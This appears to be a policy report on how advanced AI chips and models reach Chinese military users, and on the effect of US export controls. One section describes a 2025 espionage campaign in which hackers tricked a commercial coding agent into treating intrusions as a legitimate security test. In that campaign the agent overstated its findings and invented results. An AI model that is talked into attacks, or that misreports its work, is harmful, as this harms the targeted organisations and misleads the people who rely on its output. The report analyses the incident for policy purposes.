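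Procurement records are better evidence. In *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a specific chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records and the H100 in 58. Some of the A100 records may predate the ban. The buyers came from every major branch of the PLA. One cyber unit asked for servers that could run password-cracking software, which points to hacking more than to teaching.

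Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that WireScreen's John Costello claimed the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. The Wire China more cautiously notes that the records do not indicate whether restricted chips ultimately reached the military. That caution is right for the tenders, some of which failed, but signed contracts are stronger evidence. In the largest contract, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the US Entity List since 2015, ordered a cluster of 474 machines for about $55 million. Even if every machine held eight restricted chips, the cluster would have about 3,800, well under 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled to China by the end of 2025. These records exclude the PLA's classified purchases, so its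 true share could be larger.

*Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes a more recent purchase that Reuters found. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200 chips for 874,700 yuan, more than $60,000 each. The US government now licenses some H200 sales to China, but normally refuses licences for blacklisted institutions. The chips were for the university's management school, so a confirmed sale to a military-linked university does not prove military use.

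The university's cybersecurity school found it cheaper to rent. In January it signed two contracts with Chinese companies, each for the use of a server with eight H200s for seven months at about 441,000 yuan, almost exactly what the management school paid for a single chip. It wanted the servers for reinforcement learning and for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The records contain little information about where the suppliers' processors came from. The PLA's logistics force has a similar arrangement, worth 20 million yuan, with a commercial computing company called Paratera. When a military unit uses a data centre in its own country, there is no shipment for customs officers to intercept.

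Other military-linked institutions have sought Nvidia chips in small quantities. A Bloomberg review published in The Straits Times, *Nvidia's AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, found that at least seven universities with ties to the armed forces or defence industry had sought H200s, often a single server with eight chips. Bloomberg found no evidence that they had broken export rules or wanted large numbers. An Nvidia spokesperson called it "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" when China had millions of its own to spare. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department official, replied that Huawei's alternatives were neither good enough nor plentiful enough.

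Nvidia is probably right that the PLA does not depend on these chips, but even a few can be useful. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said that one such server was enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model for developing autonomous weapons or for cyber operations, and that an H200 would do the work much faster than a Chinese chip.

### Commercial models in Chinese military work

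The first widely reported case of the PLA adapting a commercial model was ChatBIT, a military chatbot built on Llama 2 13B, a model from the American company Meta. Researchers affiliated with the PLA presented it in June 2024, according to RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025). The model's 13 billion weights take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits easily on one data-centre chip. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, reported that ChatBIT beat comparable models in demonstrations of intelligence work, situational analysis and mission support. Demonstrations by its own developers are weak evidence that soldiers could rely on it.

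Llama's licence barred military use, so the researchers lacked Meta's permission. Days after Cheung's article appeared, Meta announced that American national security agencies could use Llama, though Fortune (2024) pointed out that the licence still banned military use.

By 2025 the PLA was asking mainly for Chinese models. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul and Bresnick analysed three years of procurement documents and found requests for systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit requested a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Another request was for DeepSeek to help control a group of unmanned vehicles.

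In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s to run a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. It was modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which determine how an object appears to radar and heat sensors. At two bytes per weight, the larger model needs only two H100s, so sixteen would leave plenty of room for fine-tuning. The DeepSeek model was probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, in which case the laboratory was still building on an American model.

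A PLA unit can download a DeepSeek model without anyone's permission. Any breach would have happened earlier, when DeepSeek obtained its chips or collected answers from another company's models. McFaul and Bresnick argue that private laboratories, not the Chinese government, build the country's best models, so restricting the laboratories' computing power will eventually hold back the PLA as well. This argument is reasonable for tasks that need the newest models, but weaker for translating and drafting documents, because older models do those well enough and the PLA can keep every model it has already downloaded.

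Nobody has published a measure of how widely the PLA uses these models. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (late 2025) found dozens of procurement requests for DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, whose machines run mainly on Huawei chips. The best direct testimony comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, and praised its potential for aeronautical research.

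The PLA's contract awards confirm its reliance on civilian industry. CSET studied 338 organisations that had won AI-related military contracts. Nearly three-quarters reported no state ownership, and these private suppliers won 764 contracts, more than any other group. Patent applications are weaker evidence than contracts, since an inventor need not have built anything that works. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, found PLA patent applications for using generative AI to process satellite images and write intelligence reports. The company judged it "very likely" that the PLA had used foreign models, including Meta's and OpenAI's, for intelligence work.

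Chinese military researchers also have doubts about DeepSeek's models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy warned that V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also found that response times varied, results were hard to reproduce on a strained network, and test samples were too small. Some of the research is itself careless. The academy's experts recommended V3 for small unmanned vehicles because they considered it more compact than R1, but both models have 671 billion weights, and each would need nine H100 GPUs to hold them at one byte per weight.

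*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) is the broadest survey of Chinese military demand for AI, covering more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024. Some were ambitious, such as one unit's request to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for tools to find American ships and submarines. But most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests trials, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the PLA adopted anything the projects produced, or how well the results worked. The Pentagon judged that China was still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need for intelligentised warfare, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*.

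The records therefore show that Chinese military institutions have bought some restricted chips and are trying out commercial models in many kinds of work. Some American officials go further and infer that these purchases have strengthened the PLA. That is plausible, because armies don't usually keep buying tools that are useless to them, but nobody outside China has public evidence of how large the gain is.

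### The 2025 espionage campaign

Spies can use a commercial model without buying chips or stealing model weights. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It attributed the attack with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as the first publicly reported cyberattack of this scale in which AI did most of the work.

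Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The hackers had tricked the model into treating the work as a legitimate security test. Anthropic's terms forbade this use, but the company sold access to the general public, so the hackers did not have to break in to reach the model, and controls on chips or weights would have made no difference. Anthropic detected the campaign in September because the model was running on Anthropic's own service. It would have seen nothing if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

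The 80 to 90% figure comes from Anthropic and measures the share of the work the model did, not how difficult that work was. If the model did 80% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five campaigns in the time one used to take, and at 90% they could run ten. In practice they would manage fewer, because the model overstated its findings and invented some results. People had to check its output, and the checking grows with the number of targets.

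The campaign's tools were unsophisticated and mostly open source. Woodward and Rogoyski note that such attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, so an organisation with sound basic security was much less exposed. An intelligence service that already employs skilled hackers benefited mainly by being able to try to attack more targets.

Later models probably need less help. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, for about £65 per attempt. By July the strongest closed models were completing an attack on a different simulated network in six or seven attempts out of ten. The tests used weak defences and the models' safeguards were switched off, but attacking the simulated network would have taken a human expert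 about 20 hours. Governments with few hackers may gain the most, because they can now pay for skills that would otherwise take them years to develop.

### Fighters who train abroad and states that arm proxies

Non-state armed groups can download open models as easily as anyone else, but this gives them only the software. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, describe two ways such groups can gain skills from wars that do not pit great powers against each other. Members can travel to a war zone and learn there, or a state can equip and train a group that fights on its side. Either way, the group learns to use weapons under fire and get past an enemy's defences, which is hard to learn from a manual.

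Latin American drug cartels may have used the first route. According to press reports, their members joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating the reports in 2025. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. This growth came before the reported infiltration, so training in Ukraine cannot explain it.

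Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 FPV drones and about 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the armed group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. The Ukrainian state evidently consented to the transfer, but UN sanctions on al-Qaida and its offshoots covered HTS at the time and forbade supplying it with arms. According to the same reporting, the help played only a modest role because HTS had been making its own drones since 2019.

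Both cases involved transfers of conventional drones and the skill to fly them. Kempkey and colleagues found no AI capabilities moving along these routes so far. They think transfers of battlefield skill probably make attempted attacks more likely to succeed. If AI starts to spread in the same way, they see a "realistic possibility" (roughly 40 to 50% on the British intelligence scale they use) that attacks will also become more destructive. Their estimates cover the direction of change but not its size, and depend on armed groups getting access to capable AI.

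By 2025 Ukrainian units were using software that let several drones coordinate an attack among themselves, although a single operator still chose the target. If fighters who learned to use such software took it home, a small group could mount an attack that now needs many pilots.

Armed forces can also copy what they capture. The United States took apart an Iranian Shahed drone and built its own version, called LUCAS, so America's rivals are not the only ones who benefit from unauthorised diffusion. Analysts fear that Iran could do the same with captured American drones and pass the improvements to the Houthis in Yemen or Hezbollah in Lebanon, but Kempkey and colleagues cite no case of Iran doing so.

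An armed drone needs no AI if a pilot steers it, though some accounts of armed groups and AI count every armed drone as an example. Tran's *Leveling the Battlefield* cites 440 cases in which non-state groups used weaponised drones between 2016 and 2020, but the figure is not broken down by whether the drones used AI. Neither Tran nor Kempkey and colleagues document a non-state group that used AI to guide a drone or choose a target. Iranian-backed groups did spread AI-generated images and footage after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Several attackers and plotters in 2025 consulted AI tools while planning, though there is little evidence that this made their attacks more effective. A 2025 review by the researcher David Wells found no public case in which generative AI had given terrorists a capability they would otherwise have struggled to get.

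### Why possession falls short of capability

An armed force that has a good model and the chips to run it still needs data. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that AI systems differ from other software because of what they have learned, so limits on chips or on the release of weights miss much of the military danger. To adapt a general model for finding targets, an army trains it on military data. The army may also exploit personal information about civilians that the model learned in its original training. Models have become much better at unfamiliar tasks since 2024, but a navy that wants AI to recognise a particular submarine still needs recordings of that submarine or a good simulation of it.

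More data does not guarantee good judgement either. Khlaaf and colleagues link errors by Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli targeting systems that drew on personal data, to heavy civilian casualties in Gaza. Neither was a general-purpose model, but an army that connected a general-purpose model to the same kind of data could repeat the mistakes.

Armed forces also have to connect the model to their ships, aircraft and ground units, which often use different equipment and message formats. An enemy will try to jam the links between them. If a model finds a ship in a satellite photograph within a second but the coordinates take an hour to reach a missile crew, the ship will have moved. Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA was asking companies for ways to move data across different networks, which suggests that it had not solved this problem.

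Training people is harder still. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But an officer who cannot plan an attack well may not notice when the software plans one badly, for example by assigning targets too aggressively, as V3 did. Probasco and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on such systems could lead China to misjudge a crisis and escalate it.

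Supply matters most in a long war. Chips wear out, and Thubron notes that China already has a growing trade in repairing advanced Nvidia chips. A cartel or militia has to keep finding motors, batteries and explosives for its drones, whatever software they run.

The counter-argument is that AI agents can do much of this work. Connecting incompatible systems mostly means writing software, which agents do well, so an army short of programmers might make up the shortage much faster with agents than by hiring. Agents can also carry out a series of tasks without handoffs between specialists, which Kempkey and colleagues think could cut some operations from weeks to hours. In the laboratory, agents have already designed and run chemistry experiments using robotic equipment.

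This argument is strongest for hacking, where attackers do nearly everything on a computer. The group behind the 2025 campaign needed no factory, supply line or secret data, and could attempt intrusions as soon as its agent worked. The argument is weaker for physical attacks. Kempkey and colleagues point out that agents alone cannot yet get past the screening of chemical purchases, overcome strong physical security or place a device inside a guarded building. They expect these barriers to weaken as agents gain access to purchasing systems and robots.

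Kempkey and colleagues are least sure whether AI could replace the relationships that hold an alliance of armed groups together. Iran spent four decades building a network of allies in the Middle East with training, weapons and money. AI might let another state do this faster by handling routine planning and communication, but this has no precedent. An agent can plan a convoy's route in seconds, but the convoy still needs trucks, fuel and drivers who trust the people who sent them.

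## Have export controls on chips slowed the spread?

A government can do little about a rival military's shortages of data, training or transport, but it can try to limit the rival's computing power. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 through export controls on chips, which it has rewritten almost every year. There is good evidence that the controls have left China with much less computing power than it wanted to buy, but weaker evidence that they have held back Chinese models.

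### How the American system works

An exporter has to establish what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Any of these can make a licence necessary.

BIS's list of controlled items has an entry for advanced AI chips. The entry covers chips mainly on the basis of their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length makes scores comparable across number formats, because a chip usually processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (1,980 × 8). In October 2022 BIS set the threshold at 4,800, just low enough to cover Nvidia's older A100.

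Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to about 45 countries, up from about 40 before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Under the October 2023 rules, BIS presumed that it would refuse applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but approve most of those for countries such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

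Ordinary goods can need an export licence because of their intended use. Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* explains that since October 2022 any item under US jurisdiction has needed a licence if it is for a supercomputer in China or for certain advanced chip factories there. An American company could freely sell a pump to a Chinese brewery but would need a licence to sell the same pump to one of those factories. Americans are also barred from supporting such factories, even if nothing they supply falls under the export rules.

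The Entity List, the blacklist to which BIS added Megaspeed, restricts only the companies it names, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China, and moved the effective date to 10 November 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year in Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

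The foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over certain goods made abroad. Without this rule, the controls would matter much less, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. As Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains, a product can fall under American rules simply because its maker used an American design, American design software or machines designed in America, even if it has no American parts and never enters the United States. Almost every advanced chip factory uses such machines, so BIS can forbid a factory in Taiwan to make an advanced chip for a Chinese customer. In December 2024 BIS also claimed authority over foreign chip-making machines that contain any American chip, and told sellers to presume that all foreign chip-making machines contain one.

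### From the first rule to the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration introduced the first broad chip controls on 7 October 2022. BIS later explained that the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make those critical for military advantage. The first rule covered only chips that were fast enough at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese companies could buy them legally for about a year, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

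A year after the first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended these sales. BIS dropped the test of connection speed and added a measure of performance density, which relates a chip's processing power to its size. Without this measure, a buyer could have combined many small chips, each below the threshold, to match a few large ones. BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 40 countries and to companies from restricted countries wherever they are located, so that a Chinese company could not order through a foreign branch. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) dates the requirement for foreign branches to 17 November 2023, although BIS did not spell this out until May 2026.

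Chinese companies could still use chips in countries to which they could be exported without a licence. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration responded with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, and caps for most other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, data-centre companies from the United States or certain allied countries could have obtained one authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries, while those from other non-embargoed countries would have needed a separate authorisation for each country.

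Chipmakers objected to the rule's complexity. In *SIA Comments on IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association listed provisions it considered impractical and said the list was incomplete. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Replacing the rule took eighteen months, which left the renting route open.

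Nvidia had meanwhile designed the H20 to fit under the 2023 threshold. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the ban in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. An H100 calculates up to 6.7 times as fast as an H20, but the H20's fast memory makes it good at running trained models. Epoch AI estimates that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

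John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected to the reversal. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he argued that the H20 should be judged by how far it surpassed anything China could make in quantity, not by comparison with the best American chips. He wanted a moving threshold that stayed just ahead of China's own production. This is a better principle than a fixed number, which becomes either too strict or too lax as chips improve, but BIS would need to know how good Chinese chips are and how many China can make.

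### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200s to China, with the US government taking 25%. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the H200 the most powerful AI chip the United States had approved for export to China. Trump argued that the sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so help American companies stay ahead, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). Moolenaar replied in a letter that Huawei's recent progress, reportedly one of the reasons for the decision, came from a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He said Huawei's next chip would be worse because the company would have to rely on Chinese factories (Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

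BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026. Case-by-case review applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, which include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and may ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as they have shipped to American customers. An American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in China than for one abroad.

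In the same month, the administration put a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Chips bound for China must go through a laboratory in the United States, so those from Taiwan have to enter the country first, which lets the government collect the tariff.

The number of AI chips the US government approved for sale to China became public only in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing data. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the government approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million that companies had requested. Tencent was approved for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes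 have links to the Chinese military.

Comparing these licences with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate requires a common unit. Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on 8-bit operations per second. The H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, so it counts as one. The MI325X is faster, but a chip with a TPP below 21,000 counts as at most 1.33 (21,000 ÷ 15,800).

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
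|---|---|---|
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (estimate) | About 466,000 | 660,000 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Licensed, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,000 | 879,000 to 1.17 million |
| Requested in the same period | 3.4 million | 3.4 to 4.5 million |

In six months, the government licensed between a third and three-quarters more computing power than smugglers had probably brought in over the previous two years. These figures understate the licences' benefit for running models, because an H200 has considerably more memory than an H100.

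Yet few of the licensed chips seem to have arrived. About ten companies had clearance by May 2026, but none had received chips. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Smugglers have probably delivered many times more chips than licensed sellers have.

### The rule on rented chips

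The remote-access rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 concerns how data centres use chips after buying them. Shipping H200s to an operator in Japan, for example, does not in itself require a licence, but the seller needs one if it knows that the operator provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to restricted-country companies. BIS adds up the capacity they use at one site or across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share their work and operate as a unit. The rule does not exempt foreign data centres run by American companies, WilmerHale notes, although the separate licence requirement for the five newly added countries exempts such companies.

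The seller has to find out how the operator checks its customers and whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, BIS will presume that the seller knew about the prohibited use if the operator cannot or will not answer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the test covers intermediaries. If a Singaporean firm rents the chips to train a model for a company in Beijing, the capacity counts as the Beijing company's.

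The duty continues after delivery. According to National Law Review (2026), an operator that starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese customers needs its own licence, even if it first installed the chips for someone else. Computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or videos for users, is exempt if the company files a report with BIS. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to choose which shoes to show a customer, but not to write advertisements, because the exemption excludes systems that generate new content.

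Data centres already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January. Legal 500 points out that BIS has not explained how it will judge applications, or what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline. Commerce has also warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

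### What 760 chips can do

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. A customer renting newer chips would reach it with only a few hundred. The threshold is low compared with earlier policy. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence, as a small order.

A cluster of this size is too small to train a frontier model from scratch. If the chips sustained 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a closed model's weights, would take about ten years. Chinese companies use much larger clusters in China. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz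 China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

A cluster of 760 H100s could repeat older training runs. DeepSeek reported that the final run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so the cluster could repeat that run in roughly 3,700 hours, or five months. It could easily fine-tune a published model or train a student on another model's answers. It could also run 47 copies of a one-terabyte model, at sixteen chips each. It would be more than enough for much research on new algorithms, which often needs fewer than eight chips, by the estimate Scher cites.

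The rule is therefore aimed at Chinese AI companies that train large models abroad. It does almost nothing to stop a military laboratory that needs one server with eight chips for fine-tuning. A company could also try to use 7,600 chips in total by staying below the limit at each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one model that way, because the sites would have to exchange data constantly and BIS would then treat them as linked. But separate sites would work well for running many copies of a finished model or many small experiments.

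### China's chip output and its share of computing power

Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will be less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and could be around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, David Feith cites a similar estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei's output at 1 to 2% of American output this year.

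The shortage is mainly in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026, and this gap will shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, the 2028 gaps give Nvidia a 99-fold lead, so Huawei's output of computing power stays around 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, it would reach only about 11%.

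Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by the number of chips sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that they delivered 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025, with Huawei alone delivering about 812,000. But Huawei's chips are weaker than American ones. According to a Council on Foreign Relations study summarised by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research company, the best American chips have about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Chinese ones, and will have about seventeen times as much by late 2027.

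Most of this disadvantage comes from the controls on memory, chip-making machines and foreign factories, not from the ban on selling finished chips. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, also pointed to defects in Chinese chips and a supply spread thinly across many developers. It is uncertain how far China would have caught up without the controls, because making advanced chips is hard for any newcomer.

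Estimates of China's share of the world's computing power depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, a falling share and a smaller one than that of any of the largest American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips, which would add about 3% by Epoch AI's median estimate. A separate count based on customs records found that about 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China since 2022, and 72% in the United States.

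Weaker demand may also help explain the low share. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But the licence applications suggest that they wanted many more than they got. Companies asked for 3.4 million chips in six months, almost as many as all makers together sold in China in 2025. Some probably asked for more than they needed because they expected BIS to cut the number. Even if they wanted only half, the controls held back a large amount of computing power.

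### What Chinese developers report, and the gap between models

Chinese developers have said that computing power limits them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power. Developers who have fallen behind may find it convenient to blame a foreign government, but companies seldom advertise a specific defect in their own product, which makes the explanation more credible.

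Meituan's claim is evidence on the other side. If a delivery company really trained a trillion-weight model on Chinese chips alone, other companies probably could too, though they might need much more electricity and engineers' time.

The gap between the models themselves is harder to interpret. It did not widen noticeably during the first years of the controls, which critics take as a sign that the controls have failed. But distillation may have hidden part of their effect. The Institute for Progress estimates that without distillation, the sixteenfold American advantage in computing power would give a lead of about 13 months.

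The same method gives a rough estimate of the time the licences are worth. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. China's stock at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, was about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The 879,000 licensed chips would have raised it by 47% to 63%, equivalent to about two months. All 3.4 million would have roughly tripled it, equivalent to five or six months. These estimates assume that every doubling is worth the same, that the leading laboratories' computing power would have grown in proportion to the country's, and that American computing power stood still. They are too uncertain to settle the argument, but they suggest that licensing decisions matter about as much as distillation does.

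### Whether American sales replace Chinese chips

Supporters of the controls argue that computing power is the scarcest ingredient in AI. A country with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and use more copies of a finished model. This last advantage remains even if a rival copies or steals the model. The Institute for Progress estimates that, with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power in 2026 as China, depending on how one measures Nvidia's latest chips. Supporters think it would be foolish to give up this lead by selling chips to China, and that even a few months' delay is worthwhile because it gives the United States time to strengthen its defences.

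The critics' best argument is that controls give China a reason to build its own industry. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was 55% in 2025, down from the 95% it claims to have had before the controls. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says Chinese customers could get used to local suppliers and programmers could write for Chinese software platforms. Nvidia might then have few buyers left even if the United States lifted the controls. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, compared the policy to the loss of America's telecommunications industry in an April 2026 interview quoted in Futurum's *Escape Velocity*.

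Trump's case for selling the H200 depends on American chips replacing Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress thinks they would instead add to the Chinese supply, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. Epoch AI's work on memory supports this. If memory limits Huawei's output, a Chinese company that buys an H200 does not leave a Huawei chip unsold, because another buyer will take it. Beijing has also limited the effect of American sales by restricting imports of the H20, and the institute expects it to keep reserving part of the market for Chinese makers.

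The critics' argument is stronger for the longer term. A company that sells everything it makes at high prices has money to invest, and experience with Chinese software will still be useful after the memory shortage ends. But the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips before the controls, and it refuses some American chips that are available to it. Allowing sales might slow the switch to Chinese chips, but would probably not stop it.

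The controls also cost American companies revenue. The H20 alone brought in almost $18 billion before the April 2025 ban. The loss is smaller when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can sell the chips barred from China to other buyers. BIS evidently thought supply was tight in January 2026, since it required exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones.

The loss of influence may matter more. Holland & Knight notes that under the November 2026 rule, a company in Israel that designs advanced chips cannot count as an "authorized" designer and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it. Customers in friendly countries may look for suppliers with fewer conditions, but so far there is little sign that they are leaving Nvidia. According to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), Nvidia still accounts for about half of the world's installed AI chips and up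 to two-thirds of their computing power.

### Exceptions

Critics also argue that the US government has repeatedly undone its own controls, and the record largely supports this. Chinese companies could legally buy H800s until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and rent top chips abroad until November 2026. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule and stopped adding companies to the Entity List while the US negotiated with China. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the remote-access rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that officials disagreed about whether to issue it.

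Supporters reply that these exceptions reflect half-hearted enforcement, and that stricter controls would have achieved more. Stricter controls probably would have limited China's computing power further. But the controls Chinese buyers actually face depend on trade talks and on companies with chips to sell. A Chinese company that expects another exception can keep its engineers on Nvidia's software and wait, while one that expects another ban has reason to switch to Huawei. By alternating between bans and exceptions, the United States has given up some of the delay that strict controls would bring and has still encouraged Chinese companies to find other suppliers.

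## Can an AI model itself be put under export control?

The United States can restrict an AI model as well as the chips that train it, and it restricted two models for eighteen days in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign person used its two newest models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The department's power to do this remains unsettled because the customer who sued dropped the case before a judge ruled.

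### The tests for software and technology

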